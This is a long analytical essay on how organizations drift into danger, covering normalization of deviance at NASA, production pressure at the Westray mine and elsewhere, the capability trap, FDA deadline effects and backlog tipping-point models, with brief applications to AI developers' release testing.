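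Legitimate learning is the hardest to tell apart from normalization. Some rules are too strict, and the 1984 analysis looks like an honest attempt to find out whether this one was. The two differ in how people respond when their new belief turns out to be wrong. In April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal. It was in a different kind of joint from the one that later destroyed Challenger, but NASA took the failure seriously enough to impose the launch constraint. An organization that was learning would then have returned to the stricter limit until it understood the joint. It would also have tested the rings at low temperatures before relying on them in cold weather, and Boisjoly had been trying to get that data since October. The six waivers are therefore much harder to justify than the 1984 decision, which is defensible.

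### A reinforcing loop

As a system dynamics diagram, the process looks like this:

more accepted damage → more flights with damage → more safe returns despite damage → more confidence in the seals → more accepted damage.

There is also a balancing loop, in which damage causes alarm, alarm leads to repairs, and repairs reduce damage. Which loop dominates depends partly on what people compare the damage with. Suppose damage grows by 10% with each flight, and a review grounds the shuttle if damage is more than 25% above the standard. If the standard is the damage on the first flight, the review grounds the shuttle after the fourth. If the standard is the damage on the previous flight, the review never grounds it, although by the 25th flight the damage is almost ten times what it was on the first.

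Real erosion did not grow so smoothly. The deepest erosion of a primary ring in a joint between segments came on the second flight. Over time, damage became more frequent and NASA accepted a wider range of it. In the simulations of Rasmussen's model, an equation moves the accepted limit, while Vaughan's five steps describe how people actually moved such a limit through analyses and signatures.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

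Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the previous 24 had all come back. It is natural to conclude that a system which has worked 24 times is safe. If the risk of losing a shuttle is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

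(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12%.

The 12% figure is the 95% upper bound, the highest risk per flight that could not be ruled out from the record, rather than an estimate of the actual risk. Even a risk of almost 3% per flight would produce 24 safe flights about half the time. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring the upper bound below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same on every flight. If the risk varied, 12% is still an upper limit on the average risk of the past flights, but not on the risk of a flight that differs from them. Challenger's final launch was such a flight, with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any earlier flight.

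A record of success is even less informative when the system changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed. Successive AI models are also different systems. Millions of conversations with one model are good evidence about how often it causes common kinds of harm, but much weaker evidence about a rare disaster that would require an ability only the next model has.

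### Experiments with near misses

Most of the 14 flights with damaged seals were closer to near misses than to plain successes. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) calls an event a near miss if it could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. A near miss shows both that disaster was avoided and that it could well have happened, and the second fact can matter far more.

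Suppose an engineer thinks a space shuttle joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint causes a loss on one flight in 1,000 and shows damage on 5% of the flights that return. A flawed joint causes a loss on one flight in 20 and shows damage on half of the flights that return. After one safe flight with damage, the engineer should raise the probability that the joint is flawed from 50% to 90%. An engineer who records only that the shuttle returned would lower it to 49%.

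Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people tend to treat near misses as successes. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same is true at work, a manager who asks staff for probabilities could miss the change. In remarks quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley suggested that people treat near misses this way because they like to credit past outcomes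 to their own control rather than to chance.

Later experiments by Tinsley and colleagues found that the effect can be reversed. People took fewer precautions against hazards such as hurricanes when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In the diagram, the same safe return can therefore strengthen either the reinforcing loop or the balancing one, depending on how people describe it. The tasks were short and nobody's life was at stake, so the experiments support one link in the loop but don't show how strong that link is in an organization with formal reviews.

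### Evidence from organizations

One sign that a whole organization has normalized deviance would be that people stop reporting anomalies that still occur. Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors looked for this in 2013 by counting the anomalies reported on shuttle missions over time. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the count fell in the years before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Dillon's team thought that NASA had probably got used to the anomalies rather than fixed them. The count alone cannot show which happened, and the same is true of a shrinking backlog of test findings. There is more evidence about Columbia. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA downgraded the problem only months before a piece of foam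 fatally damaged the wing.

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 publications and kept 33. Fourteen of these concerned healthcare, and the rest ranged from oil and gas to railways and firefighting. They extracted every passage on normalization, sorted them into seven themes, and drew a loop much like Vaughan's. In it, shortcuts that do no harm make people less sensitive to risk, which encourages more shortcuts. Pressure to produce, badly designed procedures, leadership and culture all strengthen the loop, and responding early to warning signs can interrupt it.

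Experienced pilots reported getting used to the risks of bad weather, and took more of these risks than less experienced pilots did. On some rail journeys, drivers routinely passed one cautionary signal after another without ever reaching a clear one.

The review is thin evidence, though. It labels 13 of the 33 publications as conceptual articles, and only about five drew on their own interviews, focus groups or observation. A single researcher did the coding, and nobody had tested the resulting loop. The themes were also unevenly spread across industries. A dulled sense of risk, for example, came up in eight of nine publications on energy and process industries but in only three of the 14 on healthcare. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies the concept to AI developers, cites the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics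 in every sector examined. That claim is too strong, because the review included only publications that discussed normalization. The review does show that people in many industries find the concept useful for describing what they see.

### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

The case studies have the same problem. Researchers chose Challenger because it exploded, so the case doesn't show how often organizations accept similar deviations without an accident. If 900 of 1,000 organizations have normalized some deviation and disasters strike ten at random, about nine of those ten will have normalized one. Someone who investigates only the disasters will find normalization in nearly all of them, even though it had no effect on which organizations were struck.

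The participants in the conference call before the launch made a small version of this mistake. To decide whether cold mattered, they compared two flights with damage, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and some concluded that temperature made no difference. The Presidential Commission later plotted the damaged flights alone and then all the flights together. The first plot shows no obvious pattern among the seven flights with heat damage in the joints between segments, which flew at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The second shows that damage was more common in the cold. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters engineers could examine. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. All four also flew after NASA had raised the pressure of the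 leak test, but even among the 15 flights after that change, the chance was about 1 in 90.

Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. Vaughan's book on air traffic control, *Dead Reckoning*, partly fills this gap. Vaughan (2024) calls it her "negative case", a study of a system that mostly gets things right. One such case can suggest what protects an organization, but it can't show how often normalization ends in failure. The near-miss experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenters decided who received which information, but they don't measure that rate either.

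NASA's files might show whether its handling of the Challenger O-rings was typical. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and engineers' charts recorded anomalies in other parts as acceptable too. Most of these decisions never led to the loss of a shuttle. In other cases, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, NASA stopped flying until it had made a permanent repair. A researcher could take every anomaly that NASA accepted in the first 24 flights, regardless of what happened later, and count how many were fixed, how many stayed harmless and how many got worse. If accepted anomalies usually stayed harmless or led to a repair, the O-rings would be a rare failure of a process that mostly worked. If NASA kept widening its limits for most of them, the Challenger accident would look much less like bad luck.

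## Production pressure

Production pressure is pressure to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply, which competes with safety work for time and money. It includes the cost gradient in Rasmussen's diagram. System dynamics models show how the pressure can reinforce itself, because neglecting safety leads to lost output, which makes managers push harder.

Competition among companies, including AI developers, creates production pressure by setting a pace that no single company chooses. A deadline concentrates the pressure on one date, and investors apply it every quarter. eBay's shares, for example, fell 22% when its earnings came in one cent below analysts' forecast (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). Managers add their own targets. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Repenning and Sterman describe a boss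 who made a project manager phone in every hour until a late prototype met its specifications.

Targets also tend to rise once people meet them, as in Morrison and Wears's simulation. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues drew this kind of feedback loop for the space shuttle's launch rate and named it "Pushing the Limit" in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005).

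### Why savings show up before losses

The imbalance in feedback that Dekker described also occurs outside airlines. Managers anywhere can count output, but not the accidents that safety work prevents. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) describes the same imbalance at a drug regulator. Anyone can see when the regulator misses a deadline, but the costs of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

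Suppose, using invented numbers, that dropping an inspection saves 520 working hours a year but raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 2%, and that an accident loses 100,000 hours. The added risk loses 1,000 hours a year on average, nearly twice what the cut saves. Yet managers who drop the inspection have a 90% chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 95% for those who keep it, so most who drop it will see only the savings over that time.

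Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that performance and safety seem to conflict because organizations judge them over different periods, and that looking further ahead eases the conflict. A longer view helps most if the people who decide to cut safety efforts will still be at the organization when the resulting loss occurs.

Dulac and colleagues note that accidents usually come years after safety work is cut, and that this delay encourages further cuts. In their first, simple simulation of NASA, risk repeatedly rose gradually and unnoticed as budgets shrank and complacency grew. They concluded that a programme needs careful safety scrutiny just when it seems highly successful.

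### The safety archetypes

Two of Marais and Leveson's archetypes, mentioned earlier, are understanding that lags behind technology and safety goals that erode. The others describe how reasonable responses to incidents can go wrong.

| Archetype | How safety declines | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Strict oversight reduces accidents, then looks expensive and unnecessary. Managers or regulators cut it, and accidents return after a delay | Set the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk |
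| Decreasing safety consciousness | A programme eliminates small incidents, and with them the reminders that kept people alert | Add new kinds of safety measures rather than perfecting one |
| Side effects of fixes | Managers discipline workers or write more detailed procedures. Workers hide problems or follow flawed procedures blindly | Identify the fundamental problem before choosing a fix |
| Fixing symptoms | A quick repair removes the visible problem, and with it the demand for a deeper solution | Look for the conditions that allowed the accident |
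| Incident reporting schemes | Managers reward workers who report the fewest incidents, so workers stop reporting them | Encourage reports instead of rewarding clean records |

Production pressure enters these loops at different points, reducing oversight through budget cuts and favouring quick repairs over slow ones. Marais and Leveson imagine an aircraft rudder that fails because of poor maintenance. The airline may respond by improving the rudder maintenance procedure, even though the mechanics did the work badly because managers were pushing them to finish more aircraft. The new procedure would leave that pressure in place, so another part could fail next.

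Marais and Leveson's advice about small incidents is more debatable. They suggest that extremely safe systems may have to tolerate some errors, incidents and even accidents to avoid disasters. Their example is an Air Force system in which a pressure relief valve had a backup. An operator sent the command to open the main valve. The valve stayed shut, but its indicator light came on because the light showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator thought the valve was open and left the backup closed, and the system exploded. Engineers had also thought they didn't need to examine the wiring, because they trusted the backup. The case shows that a safety measure can hide a fault, but it doesn't show that tolerating incidents would have revealed this one, which a test of the valve might have found with less harm.

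### The Westray mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, killing 26 miners. The mine had been operating for about a year. Cooke (2001), in *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, built a simulation from the public inquiry's findings and other accounts of the disaster. Westray had a contract to supply a power company with 275,000 tonnes of coal a year. The power company had to pay for that coal even if it didn't need it, but not for coal the mine failed to deliver. Roof falls and other incidents kept interrupting production. Experienced miners left, and by late 1991 only 15 of the mine's 70 miners were certified to work in a coal mine.

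In the simulation's main reinforcing loop, incidents destroy part of the mine's capacity, and unfilled orders pile up. Managers then push harder for coal and become less committed to safety, which causes more incidents. Balancing loops work against this, because both managers and miners become more careful when incidents rise above the normal rate. Leaving out some delays, the equation for managers is:

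target commitment = current commitment × (relative incident rate)^0.4 / (relative drive to produce)^0.4.

Both relative quantities equal 1 in normal times. If managers want 50% more coal than usual, the target falls 15% below their current commitment, which then moves towards the target with a delay of 13 weeks. The target falls along with the commitment, so the decline stops only when incidents have also risen by 50%, which offsets the extra demand for coal because the two exponents are equal.

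Managers can also want far more output than the mine can produce. Cooke assumes that they try to clear excess orders in eight weeks. If 36 weeks of orders have piled up, instead of the normal four, managers want about five times the usual output, but the mine can never exceed its contract rate by more than 27%. Incidents would then have to reach five times the normal rate before managers' commitment stopped falling.

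Cooke ran the simulation with different losses and different values of the second exponent, which sets how strongly the drive to produce reduces commitment to safety.

| Normal incidents per week | Capacity lost per incident | Exponent for production pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.4 | Everything stays constant |
| 1 | 1% | 0.4 | Orders return to normal within two years; incidents and commitment fluctuate for longer |
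| 4 | 5% | 0.4 | Incidents grow exponentially; capacity falls to a third within a year |
| 4 | 5% | 0.3 | Incidents swing between 15 and 50 a week, with about 150 weeks per cycle |
| 4 | 5% | 0.01 | Incidents stay under control and return to normal after about 900 weeks |

In the run with one incident a week, miners' commitment peaks a year after managers' commitment does. Cooke compares this lag to workers waiting for proof that a safety campaign is serious. Incidents rise and fall for years even though nothing outside the mine has changed, so a manager who launched a campaign when incidents peaked could easily take credit for a decline that would have happened anyway.

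In the run that ends in disaster, managers first train their new miners, and average experience recovers. After about 25 weeks, experience falls again because training loses its effect and both managers and miners care less about safety. Less experienced miners produce less coal, so managers hire more miners, which puts more people underground as the danger grows.

Cooke's main recommendation is to weaken the link between production pressure and commitment to safety, as in the last run. With an exponent of 0.01, a 1% rise in incidents is enough to offset a 50% increase in the drive to produce. Under this policy, capacity still collapses and takes about 30 years to recover, so the owners would probably have closed the mine, but Cooke argues that they could have run it safely until then.

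In a test of the model that started with just one miner, managers who faced no incidents hired quickly, provided little training and ended up needing 85 miners. With one incident every ten weeks, they trained people properly and needed only 69. This result fits Marais and Leveson's claim that people need reminders of danger, but it isn't independent evidence for the claim because it follows directly from an equation in which only incidents can raise managers' commitment.

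The disastrous run also depends on extreme inputs. Four incidents a week, each destroying 5% of the mine's capacity, remove a fifth of it every week, 20 times as much as in the run with normal losses. Cooke had no data for many of the relationships and chose 0.4 for the exponents because it seemed reasonable. The simulation models incidents rising out of control, not an explosion, and it leaves out regulators and the geology of the coal seam. Cooke concedes that the seam may have been so unstable and full of methane that no amount of commitment would have prevented the disaster. The simulation is useful because it shows that the same loops can produce recovery, endless swings or collapse, depending on how much capacity each incident destroys and how strongly managers react to unfilled orders.

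### The capability trap

Pressure can reduce output even without an accident. Repenning and Sterman studied improvement programmes in more than a dozen companies and found that most got stuck in what they call the capability trap. They start from a simple relationship:

output = hours spent working × capability.

Capability, the amount an hour of work produces, is a stock that grows with maintenance, training and better methods and erodes without them. Managers who want more output can have people work harder, which helps immediately, or improve the process, which takes months for a simple machine and can take years for product development. Once people have no more overtime to give, they can only work more by spending less time on improvement. Capability then falls, output falls short again, and managers ask for still more work.

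In another example with invented numbers, a team has 40 hours a week. It spends 32 hours on production and eight on maintenance, just enough to keep its capability at one unit an hour. Capability would fall by 5% a month with no maintenance and by 2.5% with four hours a week. Managers now raise the weekly target from 32 units to 36.

| Month | Production hours | Maintenance hours | Units per hour | Weekly output |
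|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 0.98 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 0 | 0.87 | 34.6 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 0 | 0.82 | 32.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 0 | 0.78 | 31.3 |

For four months the higher target looks like a success. By month seven the team does no maintenance and produces less than it did before. Going back to eight hours of maintenance would stop the decline but cut output to 25 units. To rebuild its capability, the team would have to do even more maintenance and produce even less for a while, just when its managers are most worried about output.

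Supervisors who postpone maintenance gain production time and save money at first, and the machines break down only later. Repenning and Sterman call the months before the breakdowns a "grace period". Similarly, a software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time doesn't see the consequences until weeks or months later, when bugs turn up in testing.

The theory concerns productivity, but maintenance often protects lives too. *The Capability Trap* applies the theory to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge between Minneapolis and St Paul. Safety work is even more exposed to the trap than ordinary maintenance, because managers have a reason to look at a neglected machine once it produces less, but a neglected safety check may not affect output for years.

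### When safety and output rise together

The same loops can run in the other direction. When better maintenance reduces breakdowns, staff have more time for maintenance. Cooke and Rohleder, in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk*, argue that this happened at a chemical plant in Decatur, Alabama. NOVA Chemicals acquired the plant in 1990, after its previous owners had neglected maintenance for 15 years. Three years later it still had frequent breakdowns, a poor safety record and many customer complaints. In 1994, after a very bad safety audit, NOVA brought in a new site manager. The company replaced managers who could not change, trained employees and involved them in solving problems.

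The plant had no lost-time injuries in four years, and minor injuries fell from six or seven a year to two at most. Production rose by 70%, and uptime rose from 84% to 93%.

These impressive results don't establish that safety caused the extra output. Running the plant for more of the time would explain only about an 11% increase in output, so most of the 70% must have another source. A good manager might also have improved safety and production separately, and a plant at its worst point is likely to get better anyway. The account is based on interviews with 10 to 12 people at the site and has no comparison plant, and Cooke had once been NOVA's director of safety. Still, Decatur shows that a plant can become safer while producing more, which refutes the idea that improving safety always reduces output.

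How managers use the time they gain partly determines whether the loop builds or erodes capability. In Repenning and Sterman's successful cases, leaders deliberately used that time for further improvement. In many others, cost and schedule pressure soon led to layoffs or higher targets, and capability stalled or fell again.

Staffing also affects safety. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated an organization in which busy employees skip safety tasks and managers step in when there are too many incidents. When the workload rose permanently by 5%, managers restored safety, and the organization hired enough people to do the extra work properly. When the workload instead varied randomly around its old average, with a standard deviation of 5%, safety began to slip at around month 20 and did not fully recover. Like the bank that Oliva studied,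 the organization came to base its staffing on the shortcuts employees took during busy periods. The small surges did more damage than the permanent increase because none of them clearly showed a need for more staff.

The most effective remedy in Lyneis and Madnick's simulation was to staff the organization as if employees completed every safety task. Learning from incidents helped much less on its own, because employees under pressure stopped following even the improved rules. But protecting time for safety made the organization far less productive. The results of Cooke's simulation are more optimistic because each incident destroys capacity, so preventing incidents protects output. Lyneis and Madnick don't model any benefit of safety to output, although they say one may exist.

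Both assumptions can be right for different organizations. A plant that breaks down every week can recover the cost of safety work through higher production, as Decatur may have done. Where accidents are rare but catastrophic, safety work may bring no visible return for years, and the loop will not produce improvement by itself. Someone has to protect the time and money for safety even though doing so brings no visible gain in output.

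### Injuries near earnings forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017) measured the effect of pressure directly in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They compared injury rates in US firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with rates in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers of firms that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have taken special steps to get there. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 firms (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017).

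According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, or one more injured worker for every 216. After controlling for other factors, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. They linked the difference to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending (costs that managers can easily postpone).

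Financial weakness alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just reached them. But the researchers did not assign pressure at random, so something else, such as a late rush of orders, could have both raised a firm's earnings to the forecast and tired its workers. The comparison may also understate the effect of pressure, because firms that cut corners and still missed their forecasts are counted in the group with fewer injuries. Ordinary injuries are also weak evidence about the risk of a disaster, since a mine can reduce cuts and falls while methane builds up.

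Scrutiny from stock analysts can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers of firms with more analyst coverage are also more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. The two findings are compatible if analysts' scrutiny generally encourages safety but a forecast just within reach tempts managers to neglect it.

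### Drug approvals near deadlines

In 1992 a US law set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and required drug companies to pay fees to fund more staff. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals then bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and severe warnings.

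The size of the effect is uncertain. Harvard Gazette (2008) reported on an earlier study by Carpenter, which compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved in the months after it. Drugs approved before the deadline were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons and two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later* put the same study's figures at more than five times for withdrawals and more than four times for black-box warnings. FDA officials disputed the study.

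Comparing drugs approved before and after a deadline shows that the difficulty of some drugs is not the whole explanation for later problems. If it were, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most problems, because difficult drugs would take longer to review. However, reviewers chose which drugs to finish on time, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Carpenter and colleagues also compared similar drugs with each other, but they still caution about inferring cause without an experiment. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that harm might arise because reviewers close to a deadline give too little attention to the final steps, such as label warnings and risk management plans.

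A simpler comparison gives a smaller difference. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law received a new black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. This is weaker evidence about the deadlines themselves, because the law also provided money for staff, and both the drugs and the methods of monitoring them may have changed. Even if the deadlines caused more safety problems, they also brought useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the overall effect may have been beneficial.

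## Overload and tipping points

A deadline does little harm to a team that has almost finished, but it is more dangerous when unresolved problems have piled up, because a long backlog can slow down the people trying to clear it, as in the earlier example of test findings. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a system dynamics model of this effect in *Disaster Dynamics*. They asked whether ordinary problems, each with a known solution, could bring an organization down by their number alone. Earlier research on disasters had concentrated on events that nobody knew how to handle.

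Their first case was the collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people. Both aircraft had landed there because a bomb attack had closed their destination. The KLM crew were close to their limit on working hours, the runways were narrow for a 747, the control tower's messages were garbled, and cloud was drifting down the runway. An experienced crew could have dealt with any one of these problems, but together the problems used up the crew's attention, until the captain took off without clearance and hit a Pan Am aircraft hidden by the cloud. The other case was the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its crew had seven minutes to identify the aircraft while also fighting gunboats with a jammed gun.

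### Why there are two balances

The stock in the model is the number of problems that people have not yet resolved. Harder problems count for more, and a problem that someone handles wrongly stays in the stock. Three equations describe what happens:

change in pending problems = arrivals − resolutions

stress = pending problems / (desired resolution time × normal resolution rate)

resolution rate = normal resolution rate × f(stress).

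At a stress of 1, people can clear the backlog in the desired time at their normal pace. At a stress of 2, they would have to work twice as fast. The function f rises at first, because people speed up under moderate pressure, and then falls as they lose track of what they are doing. Rudolph and Repenning took this shape from the Yerkes-Dodson law, a much-disputed rule in psychology.

If problems arrive at a steady rate, the backlog stays constant when people resolve them at the same rate. When the resolution rate rises and then falls as the backlog grows, it usually matches the arrival rate at two backlog sizes. The smaller one is stable, because a few extra problems make people work faster and the backlog shrinks back to where it was. At the larger one, a few extra problems slow people down, so the backlog grows and slows them further. This unstable balance is the system's tipping point.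 A backlog just below it shrinks, while one just above it keeps growing even if nothing else goes wrong.

The tipping point lies beyond the peak of the curve, so a team whose output has started to fall can still recover as long as it resolves problems faster than they arrive.

### Small surges and bad luck

Rudolph and Repenning set the normal resolution rate at 10 problems a minute. When they doubled the arrival rate for one minute, people worked faster and the system soon returned to normal. When they raised it by 120% for one minute instead, the resolution rate rose briefly, then dropped below the arrival rate and kept falling, and the system never recovered.

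In two further runs, arrivals averaged 10 a minute but varied randomly. The system coped when the standard deviation was 1, but when it was 2, the system coped for more than 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes. Across 1,000 simulations at each of 12 levels of variation, average survival time fell exponentially as variation increased. At the lowest level, some systems lasted 78 minutes and other, identical systems lasted up to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days), purely by chance.

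These simulations are illustrative. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, a review of safety models, classes the work as theory development, but Cooke's simulation of the Westray mine as a case study.

### The tipping point of a test team

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a team that normally resolves 10 test findings a week. Let f(stress) = stress × (3 − stress) / 2. This curve equals 1 at a stress of 1 and again at 2, peaks at 1.125 in between, and reaches zero at 3. If 10 findings arrive each week, the unstable balance lies at a stress of 2, and the backlog at the tipping point is:

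2 × desired resolution time × 10.

A team with six weeks to resolve its findings starts to collapse above a backlog of 120, compared with 20 for a team with one week. Both thresholds also change with the inflow.

| New findings per week | Usual backlog, six weeks | Tipping point, six weeks | Usual backlog, one week | Tipping point, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 130 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 10 | 20 |
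| 11 | 77 | 103 | 13 | 17 |
| 11.25 | 90 | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | Never settles | – | Never settles | – |

Going from 10 to 11 findings a week more than halves the distance between the usual backlog and the tipping point. At 11.25 findings a week, the team is working at its maximum output and cannot absorb any surge. Rudolph and Repenning also found that a smaller shock can tip a system that works harder on average.

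If 50 extra findings arrive at once, the six-week team has a backlog of 110, which falls to 107 after four weeks and 94 after 16. With 70 extra findings, the backlog starts at 130 and grows to 135 after four weeks and 179 after 16, by which time the team resolves almost nothing. The two cases look much alike in the first month, when one backlog shrinks by slightly less than one finding a week and the other grows by slightly more than one. The one-week team has less warning, since a surge of only 12 findings brings it to a standstill in two to three weeks.

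A shorter deadline can bring the team to its tipping point without any new findings. If a manager cuts the resolution time from six weeks to three, the tipping point drops from 120 open findings to 60, the team's usual backlog.

Stopping to think can also push a team past the tipping point. A team with 115 pending findings would recover if it carried on working. If it instead spends a week rethinking its methods and resolves no findings, the backlog grows to 125 and the team won't recover. For this reason, Rudolph and Repenning favour rules that people set in advance and follow without debate, such as the fixed time at which climbers on Everest turn back whether or not they have reached the summit. But this advice applies only to familiar problems. New ones require people to stop and question their assumptions. Many crises, perhaps most, involve both kinds of problem, as Rudolph and Repenning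 accept, and testers of a frontier model can expect both too.

The other remedy is to shed work. Rudolph and Repenning describe a night on an aircraft carrier when several aircraft with mechanical faults were waiting to land. The crew sent the worst affected aircraft to an airstrip on land. That aircraft ran out of fuel and its two pilots ejected unhurt, but the others landed safely. The decision cost at least $38 million and may have prevented a much worse accident. A test team can shed work more easily, by declaring findings acceptable or leaving them open at release. The model omits this option and requires people to resolve every problem to survive. Shedding work this way would save the team from collapse but leave the unresolved problems in the released product.

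### The dispute over the stress curve

The 1908 Yerkes-Dodson experiment used electric shocks on mice in a maze. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, point out that the experiment dealt with animal learning and is only loosely related to how people perform under stress. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, concludes that the Yerkes-Dodson law has no empirical basis, and that managers still use it to justify keeping their staff under stress.

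Rudolph and Repenning knew of such criticism. They defended the curve for situations in which people must resolve problems within minutes or, at most, a few hours, but acknowledged that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often fail to find it. Release testing can take weeks, so their reading of the evidence gives little reason to assume the curve applies there.

Workplace research offers little support for the rising half of the curve. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples covering 35,265 employees and found that, on average, all seven stressors it examined, including overload, were associated with worse performance. However, a simple correlation cannot rule out a curved relationship. Results from diary studies, which follow people from day to day, are more mixed. *A Dynamic View of the Challenge-Hindrance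 Stressor Framework* (2024) reports that all daily stressors cause strain, which is associated with lower performance, but that "challenge" stressors, which include workload, also have some positive effects.

*Clarifying the inconsistently observed curvilinear relationship between workload and employee attitudes* suggests that surveys may miss a curve in the effects of workload because the usual questionnaires do not cover the full range of workloads, although that study concerned job satisfaction and well-being rather than output. Workload may also be the wrong focus. HRD's *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* reports on a meta-analysis of 515 studies in which not knowing what the job required did more damage than having too much to do.

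The dispute matters less for the model than it first appears, because a tipping point requires only the falling half of the curve. A team that worked at a constant speed until it was overloaded, and then slowed down, could still reach a backlog from which it would not recover. For that to happen, its output has to fall below the rate at which work arrives. Rudolph and Repenning's claim that a tipping point exists as long as mounting stress eventually reduces performance is therefore slightly too strong. If an overloaded team still resolves nine findings a week and only eight arrive, its backlog will shrink however long it is. None of these surveys measured whether output falls that far.

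Hospitals provide some evidence of a tipping point on a scale of days. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 patients with high-risk conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 83 German hospitals. Deaths did not increase with occupancy until 92.5% of a department's beds were full, and then rose quickly. About 17% of the patients were in a department above that level during their first week, and the high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them. The paper's explanation is that managers run out of spare beds, overtime and temporary staff, after which doctors and nurses cut corners and make more mistakes. The statistical analysis allowed for the possibility that full hospitals send healthier patients home early, leaving a sicker group behind.

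Kuntz and colleagues also estimate that nearby hospitals could have prevented 34% of these deaths by sharing their beds. Sharing leaves average occupancy unchanged and reduces only the variation, so the estimate agrees with Rudolph and Repenning's result that variation is dangerous in itself. But Kuntz and colleagues use "tipping point" in a weaker sense, for the threshold they found above which more patients die. They did not show that a crowded ward becomes more crowded as a result, or that it stays dangerous after the extra patients leave.

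### Slower ways to lose output

Over weeks and months, output can fall for reasons other than stress. People in a hurry skip documentation, so whoever works on the code next has to figure out what it does. *The Downside of Heterogeneity* describes another reason, in which the quickest people attract the most new tasks, become overloaded and pass tasks to others, who pass them on again. In the worst case, everyone reassigns tasks and nobody completes any.

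Staff turnover lowers the normal resolution rate. If two of ten equally productive engineers leave the team in the example, its maximum output drops from 11.25 findings a week to 9. With 10 still arriving each week, the backlog grows no matter how small it starts. If overload made the engineers leave, this becomes another reinforcing loop. Those who stay may burn out. *A Proof-of-Concept System Dynamics Simulation Model of the Development of Burnout* represents burnout as a shift from one stable state to another, so a burned-out person would not recover just because the workload had returned to normal.

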